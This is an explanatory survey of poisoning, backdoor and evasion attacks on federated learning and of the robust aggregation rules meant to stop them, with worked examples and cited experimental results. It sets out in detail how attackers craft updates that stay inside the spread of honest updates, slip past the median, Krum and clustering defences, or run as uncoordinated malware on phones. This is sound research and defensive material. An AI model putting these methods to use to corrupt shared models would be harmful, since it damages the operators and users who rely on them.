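# Federated Learning and Its Automation: Security Against Poisoning and Evasion

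## How federated learning works and where it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without collecting the data in one place. Each participant, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term and the basic method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). One of their main examples was the phone keyboard. What people type is very good material for training a model to predict the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages, which is a reason not to copy it to a data centre.

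Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, still uses federated learning. Xu and Zhang (2025) reported in *Synthetic and federated* that every Gboard production language model trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy. Differential privacy uses clipping and added noise to guarantee that one participant's data change the output distribution only slightly. Clients can also be organizations rather than phones. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) mention in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* federations of hospitals that train on medical records and of banks that train fraud detectors.

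### One round of federated averaging

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. Federated training does this in rounds. The server picks some of the available clients and sends them the current parameters and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data, usually for several passes (epochs), and every step moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error on that client's examples. The client then returns its update, the difference between the parameters it ended with and the ones it received. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and begins again. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical figures for phones of 50 to 5,000 devices in a round and 500 to 10,000 rounds, spread over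 one to ten days.

McMahan and colleagues named their version federated averaging. Write $w_t$ for the shared model at round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, $n_k$ for the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ for the total over all clients in the round. The next shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

In the original paper, the server averages the clients' locally trained models instead of their updates. The result is the same because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one.

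Letting clients take many training steps before they report made federated learning practical. Phones have slow and intermittent connections, so training is limited mainly by the number of communication rounds it needs. In the largest experiment by McMahan and colleagues, on ten million social-media posts grouped by more than 500,000 authors, a next-word model needed 820 rounds to reach 10.5% accuracy when each client computed a single step per round, and 35 rounds with federated averaging. However, the server receives only the result of each client's computation, not the intermediate steps.

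### Why a false dataset size matters

Weighting by dataset size makes every example count equally, whichever client holds it. Suppose a model has one parameter and three clients take part in a round. They report 100, 100 and 800 examples and send the updates +1, +1 and −1. The server computes

$$\frac{100 \cdot (+1) + 100 \cdot (+1) + 800 \cdot (-1)}{1000} = -0.6$$

The parameter goes down even though two of the three updates are positive. This is the intended behaviour if the third client really has 800 examples, but the server relies on the client to report that number truthfully. If the client actually has 100 examples, an honest report would have given an average of about +0.33, and any claim above 200 makes the average negative. The client could also have reported its count honestly and reached the same average of −0.6 by sending an update of −3.8 instead of −1. A server that caps the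 size of updates at 1 would stop the oversized update but not the inflated example count.

*Federated Learning* (2021), a survey from the viewpoint of signal processing, describes a problem peculiar to the federated setting, where an unreliable client can corrupt both its own contribution and the way the server processes it. In *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) tested one way to do this, in which clients overstate how much data they hold. They simulated 20 clients training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Regular clients held 2,500 images each, while malicious ones held 100 and claimed as many as the rest. With eight malicious clients, accuracy fell by 20%, even though the server used aggregation rules designed to discard outlying updates. Two more familiar attacks, swapping the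 training labels and reversing the sign of the update, reduced accuracy by only 2% to 5% against the same rules. Shi and colleagues did not test clients that claim far more data than anyone else, because they judged that a server would notice this more easily. Their federation was also small, and 40% of the clients lied and all of them took part in every round, so the result is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often an attacker could exploit it.

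The server could ignore dataset sizes altogether. *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022) compares rules that use the sizes with rules that do not, on two image datasets and a news dataset with very unequal clients. With no attacker present, the rules that ignored size did consistently worse, since a model trained on more examples tends to have lower error and deserves more weight. According to *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2021), Portnoy and Hendler suggested a compromise in 2020 in which the server truncates the reported weights to limit the effect of a false report. In the example above, a cap of 200 would bring the average from −0.6 to zero, but it would also reduce the weight of an honest client that had 800 examples.

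### Data the server cannot see

The server cannot check the count without seeing the data, and federated learning is used to keep the data hidden from the server. Confidentiality rules or the law may forbid companies and hospitals from sharing their data. An individual update can also reveal something about the examples it was computed from, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Such privacy attacks have their own large literature.

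Google's newest system moves training from phones to servers but still hides the data. Daly and colleagues describe phones that encrypt their training examples and upload them to servers with trusted execution environments, hardware that keeps its memory confidential and can prove which program it is running. Only programs listed beforehand in a public log can decrypt the examples, and the operator sees only the results those programs release. In Gboard's earlier system, the phones computed the model updates themselves. The change ought to matter for security, because a phone that no longer computes an update cannot send a false one, though its owner can still supply false text. This is an inference from the design, which Daly and colleagues present mainly as a gain in privacy and efficiency.

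Clients also hold different data, which makes an attack harder to recognise. Researchers call such data heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Avent and colleagues distinguish several ways in which clients' data can differ. People write the same word with a different slant. Photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia and from zoos. In winter, parked cars look different where it snows. Two people may continue the same sentence with different words. Some clients also have far more data than others.

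McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme case with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit and distributed them among 100 clients so that most had examples of only two digits. With one choice of learning rate, batch size, number of local epochs and other settings, federated averaging took 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 20 when they shuffled the images first. Heterogeneity does not always slow training. On Shakespeare's plays, with one client per speaking role, training with the same batch size and number of epochs took 41 rounds on the natural split and 192 on a shuffled one, perhaps because a few roles have many lines to learn from.

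Poisoning is harder to detect when clients' data differ, because honest updates then disagree. The client that sent −1 in the example may be an attacker or a hospital whose patients are older than everyone else's. A server that discards updates far from the majority will sometimes discard the hospital's. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, concludes that heterogeneous data both help poisoning and weaken the aggregation rules meant to stop it.

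How much damage one bad client can do depends heavily on the size of the federation. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device federations of very many phones or similar devices from cross-silo federations of a few institutions.

| | Many devices (cross-device) | Few institutions (cross-silo) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to about 10 billion | Typically 2 to 100 |
| Availability | A fraction at any time, often varying with the hour | Almost always |
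| Participation | Probably once per model | Possibly every round |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular client | Each client has a known identity |

If a server draws 1,000 phones at random from ten million in each of 1,000 rounds, a single compromised phone has about a one in ten chance of ever taking part, and its weight in a round it joins is around a thousandth. One hospital among ten of equal size has a tenth of the weight in every round. But the hospital is identified and under contract, while the phone may be one of thousands that the same attacker controls.

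### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Attacks differ first in when the attacker acts. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the model during training through false data or false updates. Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse for everybody or, in the extreme case, to prevent it from learning at all. Papers often call this a Byzantine attack, because in distributed computing "Byzantine" describes a component that may send arbitrary output.

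A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, called the trigger. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark is present. The classifier works normally on all other pictures, so the operator has little reason to suspect anything, and the attacker can cause the error by adding the mark. The trigger can also be a naturally occurring feature, as when the model learns to call every green car a bird, and then nobody has to alter a picture. The distinction between backdoors and untargeted poisoning is not always clear, because a trigger present in every input would ruin the model.

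Evasion takes place after training, when the model is in use. Without changing the model, the attacker alters an input so that the model gives a wrong answer, often through changes too small for a person to notice. This is much easier with a copy of the model's parameters, because the attacker can compute which changes raise the model's error most. Federated learning sends a copy to every client it selects. Avent and colleagues note that attacks of this type can frequently reduce an ordinarily trained image classifier's accuracy to zero on standard benchmarks.

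In research on poisoning, a "targeted" attack usually means a backdoor, while in research on evasion it means that the attacker wants one particular wrong answer rather than any mistake.

### False data, false updates and what the attacker knows

A malicious client can poison training at two points. It can falsify its data, for instance by changing labels, and then run the server's training program as instructed. Or it can ignore the program and send arbitrary numbers as its update. False data affect training only through the update they produce, so an attacker can achieve anything with false updates that it could with false data. Avent and colleagues conjecture that false updates are strictly more powerful, but they knew of no formal proof. They add that many more clients may be in a position to falsify data, because typing nonsense into a keyboard takes no skill, whereas replacing the update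 means breaking into the software that computes it. The client in the weighting example used neither method, since it falsified only the count attached to its data and update, which could both be genuine.

An attacker's knowledge is separate from its capabilities. A client that takes part in one round sees only that round's shared model, which soon goes out of date, while an attacker with many clients sees nearly every version. An attacker may also know the aggregation rule or the other clients' updates. Its capabilities depend on how many clients it controls, how often they take part, whether they can coordinate, and whether it can change tactics during training. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, add that a malicious client controls its own local training, including the error it minimises, the learning rate, the batch size and the number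 of epochs.

Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case that combines power and knowledge, in which the attacker knows every honest update and sends the opposite of their combination. If three clients have equal weight and the two honest ones each send +1, the attacker sends −2 and the model does not change in that round. An attacker with the same power but no knowledge of the other updates would have to guess the number. Experiments that give the attacker full knowledge are therefore more useful for finding out whether a defence can break than for estimating what a real attacker would achieve.

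Raj P V and colleagues list the server and outsiders as possible attackers, along with clients. The server can change the shared model directly. Outsiders may intercept messages or use the finished product, and those who use it can attempt evasion without having taken part in training. Avent and colleagues leave out the dishonest server because, they argue, the problem looks much the same in an ordinary data centre.

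### Two measures of success

Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. If a model labels 9,200 of 10,000 ordinary test pictures correctly, its main-task accuracy is 92%. If it labels 450 of 500 marked green cars as birds, the attack success rate is 90%.

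Main-task accuracy is enough to reveal untargeted poisoning. Detecting a backdoor also requires the attack success rate, because a successful backdoor has a high attack success rate while main-task accuracy stays close to that of a clean model. Avent and colleagues warn that even measuring accuracy for each client may not reveal a backdoor. Evaluating a defence also requires both measures, because a server could reduce the attack success rate to almost nothing by rejecting every update, but it would then have no useful model. In evasion, the attacker alters the inputs, and researchers count every wrong answer as a success when the attacker's goal is to cause any mistake.

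### Choices made by algorithm

Someone also has to choose the configuration, the structure of the neural network and the clients that take part. McMahan and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models in their first set of experiments alone, typically trying 11 to 13 learning rates for each setting. Many systems now leave such choices to an algorithm. Architecture search, for example, picks the structure of the network from a set of candidates. In federated learning, these choices depend on information from the clients, because the clients hold the data needed to compare the options. Avent and colleagues describe a typical workflow in which engineers train several variants of a model. They can compare these by sending them to clients that did not take part in training, which test them on local data. A client that reports a false score could change which variant the engineers or their algorithm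 keep, even if every client sent honest updates during training.

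## Untargeted poisoning and the rules meant to withstand it

Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients take part in a round. Four honest clients send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a malicious one sends −10. With equal weights the average is −1.2, so the parameter decreases even though every honest client's data support increasing it.

The honest updates add up to 4, so the malicious client can also make the average equal any number $T$ by sending $5T - 4$. With more honest clients, it only has to send a more extreme number. Against 999 honest clients that each send 1.0, it would reach the same average of −1.2 by sending −2,199. Averaging therefore cannot tolerate even one client that can send any value, and since 2017 researchers have proposed many aggregation rules to replace it.

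### Rules that replace the average

The server can use the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each parameter separately. In the example this gives 1.0, and it would still give 1.0 if the malicious client sent minus ten million. For the trimmed mean, the server discards the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With $c = 1$ it drops −10 and 1.1, and the remaining three values average about 0.97. This is slightly below the honest average of 1.0 because trimming both ends also removed the honest value 1.1. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

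Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, compares whole updates. Let $n$ be the number of clients and $f$ the largest number that may be malicious. For each update $\Delta_i$ the server finds the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to it, a set $N_i$, and computes

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Krum then uses the update with the lowest score. In the example $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, so each update has two neighbours. The two updates of 1.0 score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −10 scores about 240. At most $f-1$ of a malicious update's neighbours can also be malicious, so when $n$ exceeds $2f+2$ some of its neighbours must be honest, and it can only get a low score by being close to them. The drawback is that Krum discards the work of every client but one. A variant called Multi-Krum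 averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

Distance is a weak test when a model has many parameters. If there are a million parameters and two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each, the distance between the updates is $\sqrt{10^6 \times 0.01^2} = 10$. A malicious update could agree closely with the honest ones on 999,999 parameters, differ by nearly 10 on the last, and be no farther from them than they are from each other. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) made this argument in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* and proposed Bulyan, which runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then, for each parameter, averages only the selected values nearest to their median. Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$ clients, or seven to withstand even one malicious client, so it could not run on the five in the example.

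Norm bounding keeps the average but limits the length of each update. If an update is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the server scales it down to $\tau$ and leaves its direction alone. With $\tau = 1$ the five values become 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and −1.0, and their average is 0.58. The model moves in the right direction but more slowly. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) studied the method in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*

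FLTrust uses information from outside the clients. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *FLTrust*, had the server collect a small trusted dataset, of around a hundred examples, and compute its own update $\Delta_0$ from it in every round. Each client then gets a trust score, the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative:

$$s_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

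The server rescales every update to the length of its own update and averages them, using the scores as weights. An update at a right angle to the server's gets zero weight, and one at 60 degrees gets half the weight of one that is exactly aligned. With a single parameter there are only two directions, so in the example the honest clients all score 1, the malicious one scores 0, and the result equals the server's own update.

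| Rule | Result for 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −10 | Malicious clients allowed among 100 | What the server must know or choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.2 | 0 | Nothing |
| Median | 1.0 | 49 | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 49 | How many values to trim |
| Krum | 1.0 | 48 | An upper limit on malicious clients |
| Bulyan | Needs at least 7 clients | 24 | An upper limit on malicious clients |
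| Norm bounding | 0.58 with a cap of 1 | No fixed number | The cap |
| FLTrust | The server's own value | Any number, in theory | A clean, representative dataset |

### What the guarantees assume

The numbers in the table give the conditions under which poisoned updates cannot move a rule's output arbitrarily far. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a good model, and the theorems with stronger guarantees rest on stronger assumptions.

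For the median and the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues assumed that all honest clients draw their data from one distribution and that fewer than half the clients are malicious. They also needed conditions that keep extreme gradients rare. If the error surface has a single bowl-shaped minimum (mathematicians call it strongly convex), the distance between the parameters learned with the trimmed mean and the best ones is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

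$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{NK}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the malicious share, $N$ the number of examples per client and $K$ the number of clients. The median has a further term of order $1/N$. Recruiting more clients shrinks only the second term. The first depends on how much data each client holds, because clients with little data send scattered updates, and an attacker can do more among scattered updates. Phones with a few hundred typed sentences are in a worse position here than hospitals.

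Krum guarantees that the update it chooses points, on average, roughly in the direction of the true gradient, provided that the honest updates are independent estimates of that gradient and their spread is small compared with its length. The condition on spread gets harder to meet as training approaches a minimum, because the gradient shrinks while the noise from small samples remains. Bulyan's analysis assumes similar conditions.

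Norm bounding needs no honest majority, but its guarantee is weaker. If a share $\alpha$ of equally weighted clients is malicious, they contribute at most $\alpha\tau$ to the average in each round, but they can push in the same direction every round. FLTrust's theorem covers any number of malicious clients, but it requires strong convexity and a trusted dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. The server has to obtain that dataset without seeing the clients' data.

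### How attackers stay inside the spread

The malicious client that sent −10 was easy to neutralise because its update was nothing like the others. Attackers soon adopted a general strategy of finding out how much honest updates vary and sending harmful updates that vary no more than that.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) worked out how far this can go in *A Little Is Enough*. Take one parameter, and suppose the honest values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. There are 50 clients, 12 of them malicious, and the server uses the median. A majority of 50 is 26, so the attacker needs 14 honest clients whose values happen to lie on the far side of its own. It therefore looks for the point that 14 of the 38 honest values, or about 37%, can be expected to exceed on that side. In general, with $m$ malicious clients among $n$, the attacker needs $s = \lfloor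 n/2 + 1 \rfloor - m$ honest supporters and can move by

$$z = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{n-m-s}{n-m}\right)$$

standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here $\Phi^{-1}(24/38)$ is about 0.34. All 12 malicious clients send $\mu - 0.34\sigma$. Fourteen honest values lie below that and 24 above it, so the malicious value is the median.

Sending −10 from all 12 malicious clients would have made them conspicuous and moved the median only slightly further, to about 0.4 standard deviations below the mean. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, the attacker needs only two honest supporters, and the shift grows to 1.43 standard deviations.

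A shift of a third of a standard deviation can reverse the average update, because honest updates often differ from one another by more than the size of their average, especially late in training. If the honest values have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.34 turns an increase of 0.1 into a decrease of 0.24. The attacker can do this to every parameter and push in the same direction each round, while honest noise changes direction and tends to cancel out. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that rules using only the current round's updates can fail to converge for this reason. They had clients send running averages of their gradients over many rounds, which reduces the honest spread and so limits how far the attacker can shift the result. This works better for clients that take part in every round, such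 as hospitals, than for those that take part once, such as phones.

Minghong Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020) turned the attack into an optimisation problem in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. Let $w$ be the shared model that the round would produce without an attack, $w'$ the one it produces with the attack, and $s$ a list of signs that records whether each parameter would have gone up or down. The attacker chooses its updates to maximise

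$$s^{\top}(w - w')$$

that is, to push each parameter as far as possible against its intended direction. How it does so depends on the aggregation rule.

Against the median and the trimmed mean, malicious clients send values just beyond the most extreme honest ones, on the side opposite to the direction honest updates would move the model. The server trims those values, but it also trims the same number of honest values at the other end. If 20 of 100 clients send such values at the low end and the honest values are normally distributed, the trimmed mean becomes the average of the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values, about 0.42 standard deviations below their true mean. The same bias turned 1.0 into 0.97 in the first example. The median falls by about 0.3 standard deviations.

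To attack Krum, an attacker starts from the current shared model, moves a distance $\lambda$ in the harmful direction and runs its own copy of Krum to check whether the result would be selected. If not, it shortens the step and tries again. The attacker's other clients send near-copies so the harmful update has close neighbours. Once Krum selects the harmful update, the server adopts it in full. Attackers have used the same weakness to plant backdoors.

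Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) removed the need to know the rule. In the Min-Max attack of *Manipulating the Byzantine*, every malicious client sends the honest average plus $\gamma p$, where $p$ is a harmful direction such as the reverse of the honest average. The attacker takes the largest $\gamma$ for which the malicious update is no further from any honest update than two honest updates are from each other:

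$$\max_i \lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$$

A companion attack, Min-Sum, limits the total of these distances rather than the largest one.

The constraint is tight with one parameter. The honest values 0.9 to 1.1 are at most 0.2 apart, so the malicious value cannot go below 0.9. The constraint is looser with millions of parameters. Suppose each honest update lies at a distance $R$ from the honest average, in a direction unrelated to the others. Two honest updates are then about $\sqrt{2}R$ apart, so the constraint allows the malicious update to lie up to $R$ from the honest average, where its distance does not distinguish it from an honest update. The deviations of 80 honest clients mostly cancel and leave about $0.09R$ in an average over 100 clients. The other 20 clients are malicious and contribute $0.2R$ if they all deviate the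 same way.

These attacks are several years old but still serve as the standard test. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as the 2020 attacks, tested them on MNIST with 100 clients, of which 20 were malicious and knew every honest update. The attack designed for the trimmed mean raised that rule's error rate from 6% to 27% and the median's from 5% to 23%. Min-Max raised both to 19%. Krum's error rate was 10% without any attack, twice that of plain averaging. It stayed at 10% or 11% under most attacks, but the attack designed for Krum raised it to 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the error rates of the trimmed mean and the median reached 79% and 84%. The rules help against crude attacks, but an attacker with full knowledge and a fifth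 of the clients can defeat each of them.

Partial damage can be useful to an attacker. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, designed an attack that aims for a preset amount of damage, such as a loss of ten percentage points of accuracy, which might hurt a competitor's product without prompting an investigation. The attacker first obtains a mediocre model, for instance by stopping training early. In every round it measures the difference between that model and the shared one and chooses its updates so that the difference shrinks exponentially, a method borrowed from the control of machines. Pan and colleagues prove that the shared model reaches the target, but they assume that the output of the aggregation rule responds smoothly to the malicious update. The median and Krum violate this assumption, because a small change in one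 update can leave the result unchanged or switch it to another client's value. Evidence that the attack works against those rules therefore has to come from experiments.

### The limit set by heterogeneous data

So far the honest clients have all been estimating the same thing, but when their data differ, the rules can fail even without an attacker. Suppose 51 honest clients send +1 and 49 honest clients send −1. The average is 0.02, but the median is +1, the same as if the 49 had sent nothing. Krum would also return either +1 or −1. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median for each parameter is zero, so the model stops learning.

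A better rule can fix such failures, but no rule can remove all of the difficulty. For example, a server might receive +1 from 80 clients and −1 from 20. If all 100 are honest and the 20 are hospitals with older patients, the right answer is the average of everyone, 0.6. If the 20 are malicious, the right answer is 1.0. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same output, which will be wrong by at least 0.2 in one of them.

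Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) made this argument general in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Let $\zeta^2$ be the average squared distance between one honest client's gradient and the average gradient of all honest clients, and let $\delta$ be the malicious share. For every training algorithm there are problems on which the final model still has a squared gradient of at least a constant times

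$$\delta \zeta^2$$

The gradient would be zero at the best model for the honest clients. Neither more rounds nor more data per client would help, because the uncertainty comes from real differences between clients rather than from small samples. The limit can be lowered only by having fewer malicious clients, having more similar honest clients, or giving the server information that does not come from the updates.

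Bucketing, the fix named in the paper's title, brings the older rules closer to this limit. The server shuffles the updates, puts them into small groups, averages each group and applies the median or another rule to the group averages, which vary less than the individual updates. In the example with 51 and 49 clients, groups of two have averages of +1, 0 or −1. About half are 0, so the median will usually be 0, close to the true average of 0.02. But one malicious client contaminates its whole group. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, up to 20 of the 50 groups of two (40%) are contaminated, and with groups of three, the contaminated groups could be the majority.

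Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids the random grouping. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) proposed that, before applying a rule, the server replace each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. In the example with five clients, each honest value becomes 1.0, the average of the four honest values. The malicious −10 is averaged with its three nearest neighbours and becomes about −1.8. The trimmed mean of the new values is exactly 1.0, compared with 0.97 without mixing. Allouah and colleagues showed that mixing gives the standard rules the best possible dependence on the malicious share, up to constants. Neither method lets the server determine whether the 20 clients that sent −1 were hospitals or attackers.

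### Old rules with extra inputs

Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that the field does not need more aggregation rules, and that the median and trimmed mean work well if the server first makes their inputs more uniform. Their method, FoundationFL, does this by adding synthetic updates to the ones the clients sent. The server first builds two artificial updates, one from the largest value it received for each parameter and one from the smallest. It then finds the client whose update is farthest from the nearer of these two. It adds copies of that client's update, by default half as many as there are clients, and takes the median or trimmed mean of the clients' updates and the copies together.

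In the MNIST experiments, this kept the error rate between 5% and 7% under all the untargeted attacks, compared with 5% for plain averaging without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the attack designed for the trimmed mean raised that rule's error to 47% without the copies and 19% with them. When Fang and colleagues gave each client only four of the ten digits, the same attack produced error rates of 42% for the trimmed mean and 58% for the median without the copies, and 9% and 11% with them. With 45 of 100 clients malicious, no attack raised the error above 12%.

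Adding synthetic updates is not enough by itself. When the server drew them at random from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of all the clients' values, the error rate under the same attack was about 90%, far worse than with no synthetic updates, presumably because the malicious clients had already distorted the mean and spread. So the benefit depends on copying an honest update. However, in one experiment where the server used the selected update alone, without the median or trimmed mean, the attack designed for Krum raised the error to 91%, which suggests that the server can select a malicious update. If that happened in the full method with 100 clients and 50 copies, 25 malicious clients would be enough to control half of the 150 values.

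Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the rule and every client's update but cannot see the synthetic updates, because the server is secure. But the synthetic updates are copies that the server picks by a fixed formula, so this attacker could compute them and search for an update that wins the selection. The convergence theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes strong convexity and synthetic updates computed from a clean dataset, which the method does not use. The experiments do show that changing the rule's inputs, which takes little compute, stops a dozen existing attacks. Whether the result counts as an old rule or a new one is partly a question of wording, because the server now uses a different procedure to turn the clients' updates into a model.

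### Attackers who do not coordinate

All the attacks so far need information from several clients, if only to estimate the spread of honest updates, and the malicious clients usually agree on what to send. In a federation of a million phones, controlling 20% of the clients would mean coordinating 200,000 devices as they join and leave. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) asked in *XFED* whether malicious clients could attack without communicating. They imagine malware that infects phones, detects when a phone takes part in federated learning, and alters the update using only what is on that phone.

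Each infected client first computes its honest update $\Delta$. It then adds a harmful step in the opposite direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \Delta - \mu \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Choosing the length $\mu$ is difficult because the client cannot see how much other clients' updates vary. XFED estimates $\mu$ from the shared models the client has received. For each parameter, the client takes the median change between consecutive versions and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. The reasoning is that the shared model changes more when honest updates are larger, so its past changes indicate how large an update the server will accept.

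Mouri and colleagues compared XFED with earlier attacks on MNIST, with 20% of clients malicious. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed. The 2020 attack is the one Fang and Cao tailored to particular rules. FLAME and SignGuard are newer defences that cluster updates to find suspicious ones.

| Server's rule | Accuracy without attack | XFED | Min-Max | 2020 attack | A Little Is Enough |
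|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 95.0% | 81.4 | 17.7 | 85.2 | 5.0 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 6.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| SignGuard | 95.3% | 81.2 | 25.2 | not tested | 5.3 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 34.1 | not tested | 11.3 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | 8.3 | not tested | 7.4 |

The paper presents XFED as stronger than earlier attacks, and it clearly was against the two clustering defences. The 2020 attack did more damage against the median and the trimmed mean, though it also had far more information. More surprisingly, the simple rules of 2017 and 2018 lost 12 to 15 points while the newer defences lost about 80. This is probably because a clustering defence averages whatever it accepts, so one wrong decision lets the malicious updates in, whereas the median limits the influence of every value,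 whether or not it looks suspicious. The result gives some support for improving old rules instead of inventing new ones.

The attackers are also less independent than they sound. They all run the same program, and those that received the same sequence of shared models compute the same $\mu$. Most of the datasets in the main comparison, including MNIST, were spread evenly over the clients, so the honest updates were similar and so were their reversals. In further tests, Mouri and colleagues varied the heterogeneity and found that XFED remained effective, although the damage fell as the clients' data diverged, in part because the model was less accurate to begin with. The attack also needs several successive versions of the shared model, which a phone that takes part only once does not have.

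FLTrust performed best in these experiments, and Mouri and colleagues recommend it wherever the server can collect a trusted dataset. When they skewed that dataset heavily towards some classes, however, accuracy on a set of shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. Where there is no trusted dataset, they suggest Multi-Krum, provided that fewer than 20% of the clients are malicious.

### Defences with an outside reference

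If more than half the clients are malicious, the server cannot tell from the updates alone which group is honest. The median and Krum then favour the malicious updates. FLTrust avoids this problem by using trusted data as a reference, and two defences from 2026 use other references.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, assume that the server knows at least two clients to be honest. Malicious clients may behave well in some rounds and attack in others, so the server cannot fix in advance how many updates to discard. It proceeds in these steps:

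1. It reduces every update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates vary most.
2. It groups nearby points, using the distances between the known honest clients to decide what counts as near, and keeps the group to which the honest clients belong or are closest. It also keeps isolated points for now.
3. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. These can connect an isolated but honest update to the group.
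4. The server groups the points again, drops the ones that remain outside, and averages the original updates of the rest.

The last average gives every client equal weight, so that nobody gains by overstating how much data it holds.

On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and no attack, plain averaging reached 82.0% accuracy and EnCAgg reached 81.6%. When two malicious clients used the A Little Is Enough attack, averaging fell to 37.1%, the median to 31.9% and FLTrust to 56.5%, while Krum held 73.3% and EnCAgg 81.0%. With 12 malicious clients, EnCAgg still reached 80.7%, and none of the other methods exceeded about 20%.

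FLTrust does much worse here than in the experiments by Mouri and colleagues, where it lost only a few points under the same named attack. The two attacks were probably different in practice. With two malicious clients among 20, the original formula requires nine of the 18 honest clients as supporters, which puts the malicious value at the honest mean, a shift of zero. Zhang and colleagues must have used a larger perturbation to do this much damage. Their clients also sent gradients from a single batch of examples, which are noisier than updates from longer local training, and the noise makes their angle to the server's update less reliable as a guide. Two papers can therefore report different results for an attack of the same name because they implemented or tested it differently.

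The obvious way around EnCAgg is to look honest in the two directions that the server examines and do harm in the millions that it ignores. Zhang and colleagues tested such an attacker, with full knowledge of the method, and report 97.5% accuracy with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%. There is a reason to expect some resistance. A large hidden perturbation would create a new direction of great variation, and the server would then examine that one. However, plain averaging kept 73.1% accuracy against the same attacker at 60%, so the attack seems to have been fairly mild. Their own analysis leaves plenty of room for a stronger one. The bound on the squared distance between an accepted malicious update and an honest one contains the term

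$$2(n-1)(d-2)\lambda_2$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\lambda_2$ the variation along the second direction examined. For a network with millions of parameters this permits very large deviations.

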